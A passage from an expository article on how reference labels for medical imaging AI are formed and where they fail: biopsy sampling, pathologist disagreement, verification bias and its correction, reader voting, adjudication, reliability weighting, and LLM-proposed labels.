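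The numbers also depend on the definition of significant cancer. PROMIS included any cancer of grade 3 or higher and any cancer that filled at least 6 mm of a core. Only 56 men met the grade criterion, and the other 174 qualified by length alone. Prevalence in the same group of men is therefore 10% by grade alone or 40% by either criterion, and a developer who combines PROMIS with another dataset has to apply one definition to both.

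If a surgeon removes the prostate, the pathologist can examine the whole gland. *Impact of MRI/US fusion‐guided prostate biopsy on biopsy‐naïve patients*, a series from a single urologist, compares biopsy results with whole-gland pathology in 93 men, 42 of whom had cancer of grade 3 or higher in the whole gland. Random cores had identified 20 of the 42 (48%), cores aimed at suspicious areas on MRI 37 (88%), and the two together 39 (93%). Whole-gland pathology also showed a lower grade in 10 of the 49 men whose combined biopsy had shown grade 3 or higher.

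Labels from recent, MRI-guided biopsies should therefore be much better than labels from older ones, but they have their own weakness, because the extra cores go where a radiologist saw something. In *Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI*, radiologists also sent 23 lesions for biopsy that only an AI system had initially detected. Four of these, in four different men, contained significant cancer, and in one man it was the only significant cancer the biopsy found. Most datasets have no such cores, and in them the four detections would probably have counted as false alarms, along with the 19 that did lack significant cancer. *Multi-Center Benchmarking of a Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* acknowledges this problem in its own data, where nobody could check the additional lesions that the algorithm marked.

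Whole-gland pathology would settle most of these cases, but it is available only for men who have the gland removed. Ahmed and colleagues rejected it as a reference standard because it would have limited their study to men who had tested positive on a biopsy and then chosen surgery. *Optimising the number of cores for magnetic resonance imaging‐guided targeted and systematic* also accepts a less complete reference standard so that it can include men with benign results. It uses a dense template biopsy, which in earlier work had detected 97% of the cancers of grade 2 or higher that surgery later confirmed.

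How much a sample misses also depends on what the label records. *Concordance of immunohistochemistry for predictive and prognostic factors in breast cancer* compared biopsies with surgical specimens from 923 patients. The two agreed on the oestrogen receptor in 98% of patients but on HER2, a protein that guides drug treatment, in 68%. In a dataset for predicting HER2 scores from breast scans, switching between the two specimens would change the label for about one patient in three.

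### Pathologists who disagree about the same slide

Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists in eight US states each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240, using one slide per biopsy. A panel of three specialists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for each biopsy. The possible diagnoses ranged from benign tissue through atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts) to invasive cancer.

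| Panel's diagnosis | Readings | Same diagnosis | Less serious diagnosis | More serious diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 2,070 | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia | 2,070 | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| DCIS | 2,097 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | 663 | 96% | 4% | – |

Overall, the pathologists agreed with the panel in 75.3% of readings. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, notes that the set was deliberately difficult, which may exaggerate the error rate. Atypia made up 30% of the set, compared with 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. With a more typical mix, such as 63% benign, 7% atypia, 5% DCIS and 25% invasive, the same agreement rates within each category would give about 86% agreement overall. The pathologists also could not ask for more slides or a second opinion,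 which they could do in practice.

How much diagnostic disagreement affects a dataset depends on where its developer divides positive from negative. A label for invasive cancer would be fairly reliable. Many developers would rather count DCIS as cancer and atypia as benign, but pathologists find cases near that boundary hard to classify. They gave a less serious diagnosis in 13% of DCIS readings and a more serious one in 17% of atypia readings.

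A panel reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. The three specialists read the slides separately before reaching a consensus, and all three agreed on 180 of the 240. For atypia, their separate diagnoses matched their later consensus 80% of the time. There was also no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than those of the other pathologists.

Pathologists sometimes disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites work in which pathologists re-read their own cases after six months and repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS and 53% of atypia. Different pathologists agree at similar rates, so atypia seems to be an unstable category rather than one on which two groups of pathologists hold different but consistent views. The same paper cites a review of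 biopsies before surgery that found 403 discrepancies in 4,950 cases, about 8%, which is probably closer to the rate in ordinary records.

Adding more experts may not resolve disagreement about the hardest slides. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* began with ten screening biopsies on which local groups of pathologists had failed to agree. Thirteen British and Irish specialists read them, then reviewed them again at two meetings. For slides like these, a developer may do better to keep an "uncertain" category than to force a yes-or-no label.

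### From the pathology report into a table

HISTAI is an open collection of more than 112,000 digitised microscope slides with clinical information about each case. In *HISTAI*, Hewitt, Reitsam and colleagues (2026) had pathologists review 328 of the collection's cases. In the accompanying table, the pathologist's final diagnosis is in the "Conclusion" column, but a developer in a hurry would surely take labels from the column called "Diagnosis". The notes on the dataset's download site explain this, but the paper that introduced HISTAI and the project's website do not.

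The diagnoses in the two columns conflicted in 89 cases (27.1%) and matched in 68 (20.7%). In the remaining 172 or so, the "Diagnosis" entry was correct but too general. The three printed counts add up to 329. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that "Diagnosis" holds what the referring doctor thought before the pathologist saw the tissue. If so, the column has the same problem as the emergency department's working diagnosis of pneumonia, but its name makes it look like a pathology result.

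Hewitt and colleagues estimate that only about 20.7% of labels from the "Diagnosis" column would be clinically accurate. That estimate is too severe for some purposes, since an entry like "Lung Cancer" is a good label for a model that only separates cancer from other tissue. The sample was also uneven. The team found 130 of the cases by searching for brain and nerve tissue and drew another 100 from the chest and bowel collections, so the 27.1% describes these cases and not HISTAI as a whole.

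Choosing the right column does not solve everything. For 198 cases, the pathologists compared the "Conclusion" entry with the slide, and in 60 (30.3%) they could not take an accurate diagnosis from it. Few of these entries were plainly wrong:

| Problem with the "Conclusion" entry | Cases |
|---|---|
| Molecular test results but no diagnosis | 20 |
| Several diagnoses, with no indication of which belonged to the slide | 18 |
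| Further tests needed before a diagnosis | 14 |
| Diagnosis did not match the slide | 8 |

A developer can find and remove most of the first 52 by reading the text. The eight mismatches (4.0%) are worse because the table contains no sign of them, so someone has to look at the slide to find them.

A correct diagnosis can also go out of date. Of the 328 cases, 55 were diffuse gliomas, a group of brain tumours that pathologists now classify partly by their genes. None of the 55 diagnoses met the current World Health Organization criteria, and the dataset did not contain enough information to update them. Only 15 included the status of the *IDH* gene, which has been essential to the diagnosis since 2016.

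### Matching the diagnosis to the right lesion and date

A pathology report may read "grade 3 cancer, left side" when the MRI scan shows three suspicious areas, two of them on the left. The simplest way to handle this ambiguity is to label the whole patient. Ferreira, Thomas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* when they tested a commercial AI product on 959 men in Norway. They acknowledge that a model gets full credit for marking a harmless spot on the right if the biopsy found cancer on the left.

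Langkilde, Gren and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI for prostate cancer detection in biparametric-MRI screening population data*, applied a stricter rule to their dataset of 1,354 MRI examinations from a Swedish screening trial. They counted a biopsy as confirming a lesion only if both were in the same sector of the prostate. *Maximizing T2-Only Prostate Cancer Localization from Expected Diffusion Weighted Imaging* (2026) uses the public PROMIS data, in which each mapping biopsy core comes from a known zone, and labels the zones instead of outlining tumours. Zone labels are coarse, but they are based on tissue from all over the gland, including areas that looked normal on the scan.

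Outlines are more precise and depend more on judgement. According to *A Narrative Review of Artificial Intelligence in MRI-Guided Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a junior radiologist or a researcher without medical training usually draws them from the clinical report, under a specialist's supervision. The edge of the tumour on the image is therefore an estimate, even when the pathologist's diagnosis is certain.

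Datasets also differ in which lesions are outlined. *Destructive augmentations for prostate lesion segmentation on heterogeneous biparametric MRI data* (2026) combines five collections. PI-CAI outlines cancers of grade 2 or higher, Prostate-MRI-US-Biopsy outlines everything that doctors targeted for biopsy, Prostate158 outlines areas with a PI-RADS score of 4 or 5, and an in-house collection mostly outlines those with a score of 3 or higher. Of these four rules, only PI-CAI's requires a pathologist to have found cancer. Under the other three, a suspicious area that proved benign can still be outlined, so a model trained on the combined data learns from both confirmed cancers and areas that only looked suspicious. The paper reports that lesion sizes varied substantially between the collections and attributes this to the labelling rules.

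Labels are also harder to assign when a diagnosis comes long after the scan. In the Swedish data, 27 examinations belonged to men whose significant cancer was found only during follow-up. Radiologists who knew about the later diagnoses reviewed the original scans. They judged that 13 showed a cancer the first readers had missed, that the biopsy had missed the cancer in six, and that eight showed nothing. Langkilde and colleagues labelled those eight as negative, along with two more in which a biopsy during screening had found significant cancer but the scan showed no lesion.

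They also did the reverse. If a scan looked highly suspicious but the biopsy was negative, a radiologist could overrule the biopsy, and 15 of the 148 positive examinations have no supporting tissue diagnosis. The labels therefore mark cancer visible on MRI, which is sensible for training a model that receives only the MRI. In testing, they bias the comparison towards the radiologists, as Langkilde and colleagues say, because radiologists decided some of the answers. If a model detected one of the ten cancers not visible to radiologists on MRI, the detection would be scored as a false positive.

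### Verification bias and how to correct for it

All of these errors concern patients who had a biopsy, but many patients never have one, often because of their result on the test under study. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test an AI system on men from three trials. Doctors do not generally biopsy men with clear scans, so 33%, 67% and 59% of the men in the three trials have no tissue diagnosis or follow-up to check the scan against.

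Leaving out every man with a clear scan is the most extreme form of verification bias, and PROMIS shows its effect. All the men in PROMIS had a mapping biopsy, and against those results MRI had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 41%. If only the 418 men with suspicious scans had had a biopsy, the 17 cancers in men with clear scans would have been missed and measured sensitivity would have been 100%. Measured specificity would have been zero, because every man without cancer left in the data would have had a suspicious scan.

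In practice, a few people with negative tests do have a biopsy, and they make a correction possible. Suppose 1,000 people take a test, with these invented results:

| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 800 |
| Had a biopsy | 180 | 80 |
| Cancer on biopsy | 108 | 4 |
| Share of biopsies with cancer | 60% | 5% |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 120 | 40 |

If a developer keeps only the 260 people who had a biopsy, 112 of them have cancer, and the test found 108 of those. The naive sensitivity is 108 / 112, or 96%. Of the 148 people without cancer, 76 tested negative, so the naive specificity is 76 / 148, or 51%.

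The Begg-Greenes correction, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983, applies the share of cancers among biopsied people to everyone with the same test result. It estimates that 120 of the 200 people who tested positive have cancer (60%), as do 40 of the 800 who tested negative (5%). The corrected sensitivity is therefore 120 / (120 + 40), or 75%. That leaves 760 people without cancer who tested negative and 80 who tested positive, so the corrected specificity is 760 / 840, or 90%. Prevalence falls from 43% among biopsied people to 16% among everyone tested.

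In general, let N₊ and N₋ be the numbers of people who test positive and negative, and p₊ and p₋ the shares with cancer among those of each group who have a biopsy. Then

sensitivity = N₊p₊ / (N₊p₊ + N₋p₋)

specificity = N₋(1 − p₋) / (N₋(1 − p₋) + N₊(1 − p₊))

The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, those who have a biopsy are as likely to have cancer as those who do not. That would be true if doctors chose the 80 people at random, but not if they chose people who worried them for some other reason, such as a high PSA or a lump. If they chose people this way and only 1% of the 720 others who tested negative have cancer, there are about seven more cancers instead of 36, and the true sensitivity is 91%.

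The correction also depends on the biopsies being correct. People who test positive have cores taken from a target, while those who test negative usually have random cores, which found only about half of the significant cancers in PROMIS. If the 80 biopsies missed as many cancers as they found, the true share is 10%, or 80 cancers among the 800, and sensitivity falls to 60%. Specificity stays within a point or so of 90% in both cases. The corrected sensitivity is also based on only four cancers found in those biopsies. One more would lower it from 75% to 71%, and one fewer would raise it to 80%.

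If a dataset records why doctors chose a biopsy, the developer can apply the correction separately to groups such as people with high and low PSA. The assumption then only has to hold within each group. Saha and colleagues plan a similar approach using multiple imputation, which fills in each missing label many times. They start from a 3% chance that a man with a clear scan has significant cancer, and adjust it for his age and PSA using a model fitted to 1,000 fully verified examinations. They then draw 100 possible labels for each unverified man, calculate the AUC for each of the 100 sets and average the results. Variation between the sets widens the confidence interval to reflect the uncertainty from missing biopsies.

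Even a 3% rate of cancer among unverified men can matter a great deal where cancer is rare. In one of the three trials, a British screening study of 391 men, roughly 16 (4%) had known cancer and 229 had no verification. If 3% of those 229 had cancer, about seven cancers would be hidden. If MRI detected all the known cancers, its measured sensitivity would be 100%, but its true sensitivity would be about 70%. The 3% figure is also debatable. In PROMIS, 17 of the 158 men with clear scans (11%) had significant cancer, although PROMIS used denser biopsies and a different definition of significant cancer, and its participants already had a reason to suspect cancer.

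Some studies handle missing biopsies by assuming that the men without them are healthy. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* treated men as negative if they had no biopsy and their report raised no suspicion of significant cancer, and it notes that 90.4% of them also had a low PSA for the size of their prostate. This assumption is reasonable for each man and largely corrects the specificity, but it does not correct the sensitivity. In the worked example, treating all 720 people who tested negative and had no biopsy as healthy gives a specificity of 91%, but the resulting sensitivity of 97% is no better than the naive figure.

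Saha and colleagues chose a different main measure, how often the AI system agrees with the diagnosis from normal care. That diagnosis comes from tissue where it is available and otherwise from at least two expert radiologists. This allows every man to stay in the analysis, but if the system finds a cancer that the radiologists missed, the finding counts as a disagreement.

### What biopsied patients can show about screening

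The Norwegian and Swedish datasets show how much selection for biopsy can change a test's apparent performance. Both studies scored radiologists on detecting cancer of grade 2 or higher and counted a PI-RADS score of 3 or more as positive.

| | Ferreira and colleagues | Langkilde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Men included | Referred for suspected cancer, all with a biopsy | Screening trial, with or without a biopsy |
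| Examinations scored | 959 | 268 |
| Prevalence of significant cancer | 86.5% | 10.8% |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 96% | 93% |
| Radiologists' specificity | 21% | 76% |

If 10.9% of the men scanned in a screening programme had significant cancer, as in the full Swedish dataset, a health service would expect about 705 false alarms per 1,000 MRI scans using the Norwegian figures and about 214 using the Swedish ones. Selection must explain much of this gap, because a man with a clear scan could enter the Norwegian data only if his doctors were worried enough to biopsy him anyway. It does not explain the whole gap, because the hospitals and readers also differed and the Swedish labels partly depended on radiologists.

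The men who count as negative are also unusual, since 112 of the 129 Norwegian men without significant cancer had a grade 1 cancer and only 17 had no cancer at all. The specificity therefore measures how well radiologists tell significant cancers from minor ones, and gives very little information about healthy prostates. AUC has the same problem, because selecting men with suspicious scans changes the distribution of scores among the men without significant cancer.

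This happens whenever a study requires tissue. *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI*, which compared another AI product with an experienced radiologist, required a biopsy result for all 150 men. Prevalence was 63.3%, and the radiologist had judged only 16 of the men's scans clear.

Researchers can still use a dataset of biopsied patients to measure how well a model separates significant cancer from everything else that doctors found suspicious enough to biopsy, which is what a hospital needs to know about a tool for referred patients. They can also compare two readers on the same difficult scans, although the comparison isn't quite fair if one reader helped choose who had a biopsy. In the Norwegian data, the AI product missed 72 significant cancers and the radiologists missed 33, but any cancers that only the AI would have found were less likely to be in the data.

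A dataset restricted to biopsied patients cannot show how many healthy people a screening programme would wrongly flag or how many cancers it would miss in people with clear scans. The Swedish data come closer to showing this because 288 men had biopsies whatever their scan showed, and all the men had at least three years of follow-up. At the same 93% sensitivity as the radiologists, the AI system had a specificity of 52% on these men, compared with the radiologists' 76%. It raised 114 false alarms, including 66 in men with clear scans and no biopsy, whom a dataset restricted to biopsied men would have left out.

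### Endometriosis, where surgery and histology are both in dispute

Doctors agree that examining the whole gland under a microscope would give the answer for prostate cancer, but there is no such standard for endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. It often grows on the ovaries, the bowel or the peritoneum, the membrane that lines the abdomen. Doctors traditionally confirmed the disease by keyhole surgery, with histology (examination of the removed tissue under a microscope) as proof. Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The problem with the ‘truth’* that surgery is no longer the gold standard in recent European and Australasian guidelines. Their commentary explains how each method can fail but does not measure how often.

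Surgeons can see most kinds of endometriosis, but not all. Cysts lie inside the ovary, deep disease can lie under scar tissue or in the muscle of the bowel, and some surface lesions are clear and almost invisible. Pathologists have found endometriosis in peritoneum that looked normal. Surgeons may also deliberately leave a lesion alone, for example on the bowel of a patient who hopes to become pregnant. MRI can then show real disease that neither surgery nor histology will confirm. False positives happen too, because surgeons who want to help a patient in pain tend to remove anything that looks abnormal.

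Histology can't settle all of these cases. Some surgeons burn lesions away, which leaves nothing to examine. Some samples are too small or damaged by the heat and pressure of the operation. Old, scarred lesions may not meet the microscopic criteria, and finding the smallest lesions takes more sectioning than a routine laboratory has time for. A negative histology result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for most cancers, and a missing result may only reflect the surgeon's technique.

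For endometriosis, imaging has nearly the opposite strengths to surgery with histology. Ultrasound and MRI are highly accurate for ovarian cysts and deep disease in expert hands, but they miss much superficial disease. A developer could therefore use expert image readings as the reference standard for ovarian and deep disease, and surgery with histology for superficial disease, recording a negative result as "not found" rather than "absent". A single "endometriosis" column would mix labels with different kinds of error.

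Deslandes and colleagues discuss several other options, including a composite label that combines scans, surgery, histology and symptoms. They expect this label to be noisy but think machine learning methods could handle the noise. Another option is to judge the diagnosis by whether patients improve after treatment. They doubt this would work well because symptoms do not track the extent of the disease.

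None of these options removes the selection bias. People have scans because they have symptoms, and surgery because a doctor strongly suspects disease or because severe pain keeps bringing them back. Patients with mild, early or silent endometriosis are missing from all of the records, so a composite label made from those records will miss them too. Scans reach more people than surgery does, and researchers could scan volunteers without symptoms, although hardly any do so yet. Experts would have to label those volunteers by reading their images.

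## Using earlier readings by radiologists and other experts

When a patient has no biopsy, the best available evidence is often an expert's reading of the image. But experts often disagree, so a developer with several readings of the same image needs a rule for turning them into one label.

### Relying on one reader

Having only one person label each scan takes the least work. *Toward Reliable Lesion Labeling Standards for AI in Nuclear Medicine* (Poelarends, van Dalen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 papers on AI for PSMA PET/CT, a scan that uses a radioactive tracer to find prostate cancer throughout the body. Eight papers relied on one reader per scan, four used a consensus of several readers, and four did not clearly describe their method.

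A single reader makes random errors and has consistent habits, such as calling a heart enlarged more readily than colleagues would. Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2022), in *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, found that both were common. Six Danish radiologists labelled the same 100 chest radiographs twice, at least three weeks apart. The least consistent of them gave the same answer both times for only about 63 of the 100 when judging whether a radiograph showed any kind of infiltrate (a shadow in the lung tissue).

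The readers' labeling habits differed even more. One experienced radiologist marked atelectasis on 50 radiographs, while the other five marked it on between 9 and 25. The instructions did not distinguish thin linear atelectasis from the larger kind, which may explain the gap. The two novices used the vague label "decreased translucency" on 31 to 51 radiographs and "infectious infiltrate" on at most two. The two most experienced radiologists never used the vague label and marked "infectious infiltrate" on 13 to 30. If these six had divided a dataset among themselves, its infection labels would have depended heavily on who read each image.

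The novices also agreed almost perfectly on "infectious infiltrate", scoring 0.96 on a variant of kappa, compared with 0.24 for the experienced pair. They agreed because they hardly ever used the label. For a rare finding, a developer should therefore also check how often two readers agree that it is present.

Expertise matters much less for some labels than for others. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (*Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, 2023) had two people with no medical background study medical guidelines and then mark chest drains on 3,709 ChestX-ray14 images. A model trained on these labels reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 against a radiologist's own drain labels. They also compared several sets of disease labels for ChestX-ray14 images, most of them from expert reviews. They found no more than slight agreement between the sets on pneumonia, consolidation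 and four other findings, though some of the sets had few images in common.

### Taking a majority vote

A majority vote among several readers removes many random errors. If three readers each miss 20% of pneumothoraces, independently of one another, their majority vote will miss only 10.4%.

The stability of a panel's majority label depends on the finding. *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019) describes how eight radiologists labelled the 500 CheXpert test images. The official label was the majority vote of five of them, chosen at random. Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, used the eight sets of readings to simulate what other panels would have decided. Agreement was above 90% for pneumothorax and support devices but low for pneumonia and consolidation, where the majority label depended heavily on which radiologists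 were on the panel.

Percentage agreement is inflated for rare findings, but that can't explain the result for support devices, which were present in about half of the examinations. The simulation probably also understates how often two entirely separate panels would disagree, because any two panels of five drawn from the same eight readers have at least two readers in common.

Abdalla and Fine did not look at the images and had no record of how sure each radiologist had been. Their analysis shows that the pneumonia labels are unstable, but not which panel was right.

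### Settling disagreements by discussion

In adjudication, readers label the images separately, then discuss the ones they disagree on or pass them to another expert. The best evidence on what this adds beyond a vote comes from research on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade photographs on a five-step scale from none to the most severe form. The specialists then discussed every image they had graded differently until they all agreed.

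| Detecting moderate or worse retinopathy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Specialist B | 74.4% | 99.3% |
| Specialist C | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Majority of the three | 88.1% | 99.4% |

The reference standard here is the grade after discussion. By that standard, 210 of the 1,813 gradable images had moderate or worse retinopathy, and the majority vote had missed 25 of them. In 22 of those 25, the vote had been for no retinopathy. Across the whole scale, discussion changed 113 grades and raised 97 of them. This makes sense for a disease whose early signs are tiny red dots. If only one of the three specialists spots a dot, a majority vote discards the finding, but in a discussion that specialist can point it out to the others.

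Sensitivity instead fell to 85% when Krause and colleagues added the votes of three general ophthalmologists to those of the specialists. A retina specialist then reviewed the 193 images on which the general ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the final grade. The most common cause of disagreement was a missed microaneurysm, a small bulge in a blood vessel (69 images). Another 39 images involved artefacts such as dust on the lens, which the ophthalmologists had usually mistaken for disease.

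In discussion, the specialists also found that they had been using different definitions. Some had used a wider zone than the protocol specified when deciding whether fatty deposits near the centre of the retina called for a referral. They also found that the official grades did not settle every case, and they agreed on more precise definitions. The resulting labels are consistent, but another panel might have chosen different definitions.

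Krause and colleagues adjudicated 3,737 of their development images, equal to about 0.22% of the number used for training, and used them to choose between versions of the model. They credit the adjudicated labels with much of the model's improvement. But they also gave the model more training data, sharper images and a newer design, and did not test the effect of the labels separately.

The method later spread to chest radiographs. Steiner and Shetty (2019), in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, describe panels of three radiologists who discussed their disagreements anonymously online so that seniority would not decide the outcome. The team released adjudicated labels for 4,374 images from ChestX-ray14. Judged against adjudicated labels, individual radiologists found about 79% of the pneumothoraces in ChestX-ray14 but only 52% of those in a dataset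 from a hospital group in India.

### Weighting readers by their reliability

A vote gives a careful reader and a careless one equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each reader's reliability from the readings alone, without knowing the right answers. Suppose three readers, A, B and C, each decide whether 1,000 radiographs show consolidation. The counts are invented, and the last two columns give the estimated probability of consolidation.

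| A | B | C | Images | Majority vote | After one round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 65 | Positive | 99% | 99% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 45 | Positive | 87% | 96% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 45 | Positive | 87% | 96% |
| Yes | No | No | 40 | Negative | 24% | 71% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 25 | Positive | 52% | 29% |
| No | Yes | No | 105 | Negative | 5% | 5% |
| No | No | Yes | 105 | Negative | 5% | 5% |
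| No | No | No | 570 | Negative | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The calculation starts by treating the majority vote as the truth, which makes 180 images positive and 820 negative. It then compares each reader's answers with these provisional labels. Reader A said yes to 155 of the 180 positives (a sensitivity of 86%) and no to 780 of the 820 negatives (a specificity of 95%). Readers B and C each have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 87%.

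Next, it uses these scores to work out how likely each image is to be positive:

probability = πL₊ / (πL₊ + (1 − π)L₋)

Here π is the prevalence, L₊ is the chance of getting these three readings if consolidation is present, and L₋ is the chance if it is absent. For the 40 images where only A said yes, πL₊ is 0.18 × 0.86 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.0097. The other term, (1 − π)L₋, is 0.82 × 0.05 × 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.030 using the unrounded inputs. The probability that consolidation is present is therefore about 24%.

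The calculation then re-estimates each reader's accuracy, counting each of those 40 images as 0.24 of a positive and 0.76 of a negative. The new estimates give new probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. In this example, prevalence settles at 20%. A's sensitivity settles at 90% and specificity at 98%, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 85%. If the developer labels every image with a probability above 50% as positive, the 40 images where only A said yes become positive, the 25 where only B and C said yes become negative, and the final labels match A's readings exactly.

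The method rates A highest because A agrees with B on 785 images and with C on 785, while B and C agree with each other on only 700. If the readers' errors are unrelated, the best explanation is that A is usually right. But A would also agree more with the others if A had seen their answers first, and nobody can tell from the readings alone which explanation is true. With three readers and a yes-or-no label, the method estimates seven quantities from seven independent counts, so it can usually fit the data perfectly even when its assumption of unrelated errors is wrong. A developer who plans to rely on the weights should test all three readers on some images whose answers are known from other evidence.

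### Errors that readers share

Voting and reliability weighting work best when readers make different mistakes. Suppose each reader misses 20% of cases. In the middle column below, the readers' misses are unrelated. In the right-hand column, half of each reader's misses are cases that nobody can detect under the reading conditions, perhaps because the heart hides the abnormality.

| Readers voting | Missed if errors are unrelated | Missed if half are shared |
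|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% |

Adding readers to the panel never brings the error rate below 10%. Adjudication doesn't help with these cases either. In the retinopathy study, the three specialists didn't discuss images they had all graded as healthy, so those images count as healthy in the reference standard.

The labeling instructions for LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans, may have led its radiologists to make the same errors. *An Appraisal of Lung Nodules Automatic Classification Algorithms for CT Images* describes how four radiologists marked each scan alone, then saw one another's marks and made a final decision, without having to agree. They also rated how likely each nodule was to be cancer, from 1 to 5. They had no clinical information, and *Re-thinking and Re-labeling LIDC-IDRI for Robust Pulmonary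 Cancer Prediction* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that they rated every nodule as if the patient were a 60-year-old male smoker. For a young patient who had never smoked, that assumption would tend to push all four ratings too high, and averaging them would not correct the error.

These ratings became the usual labels for nodule malignancy, used in 40 of the 53 papers that Zhang and colleagues reviewed. To check the ratings, the team trained a model on LIDC-IDRI, treating ratings of 1 and 2 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant, and tested it on 180 nodules from outside that dataset that had a tissue diagnosis. The model correctly classified 88 of the 90 cancers but misclassified 69 of the 90 benign nodules as malignant, a specificity of 23%.

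Zhang and colleagues suspect that the radiologists' ratings were biased towards cancer. They may be right, but the test was also hard because all the benign nodules had looked worrying enough for a biopsy, so specificity was again measured on selected patients. A model trained on the pathology-confirmed labels classified only 62% of the nodules correctly, compared with 61% for the model trained on ratings, though its mistakes were evenly split between benign and malignant nodules. It may have had too little data, as it was trained on only 180 nodules.

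Later papers describe the ratings more carefully but still use them. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) used them as weak labels for a first stage of training and kept the 77 cancers with a tissue diagnosis and 36 confirmed non-cancers for the main stage. *NodMAISI* (2025) calls them "Radiologist Suspicion Labels", which is a better name than "malignant" and "benign". *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network* states that the scores are not confirmed by pathology, but uses them for external testing and excludes nodules with an intermediate median score from the results. Excluding these nodules makes the test easier, because they are the ones radiologists found hardest to judge.

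Other shared errors come from the conditions of the reading. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, three specialists set the reference standard for 420 radiographs without any information about the patients. All three may miss a fading effusion that is obvious only to someone with the previous day's film. Readers who learned the same definitions will make the same borderline calls, and a speck of dust on a lens can look like a microaneurysm to everyone. Showing readers the old report can also lead them all to the same mistake, as may have happened in the Colombian audit of MIMIC-CXR.

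### Asking readers to check a proposed label

Developers can save experts' time by showing them a suggested answer. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) did this for the REVEAL-CXR dataset, described in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*. They used GPT-4o to extract abnormal findings from 13,735 radiology reports and a smaller language model to match the findings to 12 labels. They then chose 1,000 of the corresponding radiographs for review by 17 chest radiologists, with three assigned to each image. The radiologists saw the image and the proposed labels, but not the report, and chose "Agree all", "Agree mostly" or "Disagree".

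For 619 of the 1,000 radiographs, at least two of the three radiologists did not fully agree with the proposal. The share with serious errors is probably lower, because the radiologists did not use "Agree mostly" and "Disagree" consistently and the team had to merge the two ratings. The final dataset consists of 200 of the other 381 radiographs, chosen to favour rare findings and images with several findings.

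Wei and colleagues believe that checking labels is faster than creating them, which is plausible, but they did not time the checks or compare them with unaided reading. The 17 radiologists made 3,000 readings to produce 200 labelled images, or 15 per image. Three unaided readers per image would have needed 600 readings. The checks would therefore have to be very quick to save time, although the team could have reduced the number of readings per labelled image by keeping more of the 381 accepted images.

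The risk is anchoring, in which a suggested answer biases the reader's judgement towards it. The high rejection rate shows that the radiologists were not just approving every suggestion. It is harder to rule out that they overlooked findings missing from the proposals, which came from reports that often omit an enlarged heart. A reader checking a list that contains only "pleural effusion" may look carefully for the effusion and pay less attention to the heart. If two of the three readers miss an enlarged heart this way, the benchmark will omit it too.

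The selection rule makes this problem worse. Language models proposed every label in the final 200, and at least two radiologists fully accepted each one, so the images on which most readers corrected the proposal are missing. A developer who wants to measure anchoring could have readers label some images without suggestions, or add a few deliberately wrong suggestions and count how many readers accept them.

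### Pain that a knee grade does not capture

A correctly applied scale can also produce a poor label if it leaves out what matters to the patient. Doctors usually grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, based on the damage visible on a radiograph. Researchers in the United States took knee radiographs from 4,172 people with the disease or at high risk of it, and trained a neural network to predict each person's reported pain instead of the radiologist's grade.

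Black patients reported worse pain than other patients, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Comparing patients with the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade reduced the gap only to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Comparing patients with the same network score reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the score accounted for 43%. The researchers concluded that the radiographs contain signs of painful damage that the grade leaves out. Doctors developed the grading system decades ago in white British patients, so what it leaves out could affect some groups more than others. In the researchers' simulation, using the network's score instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%.

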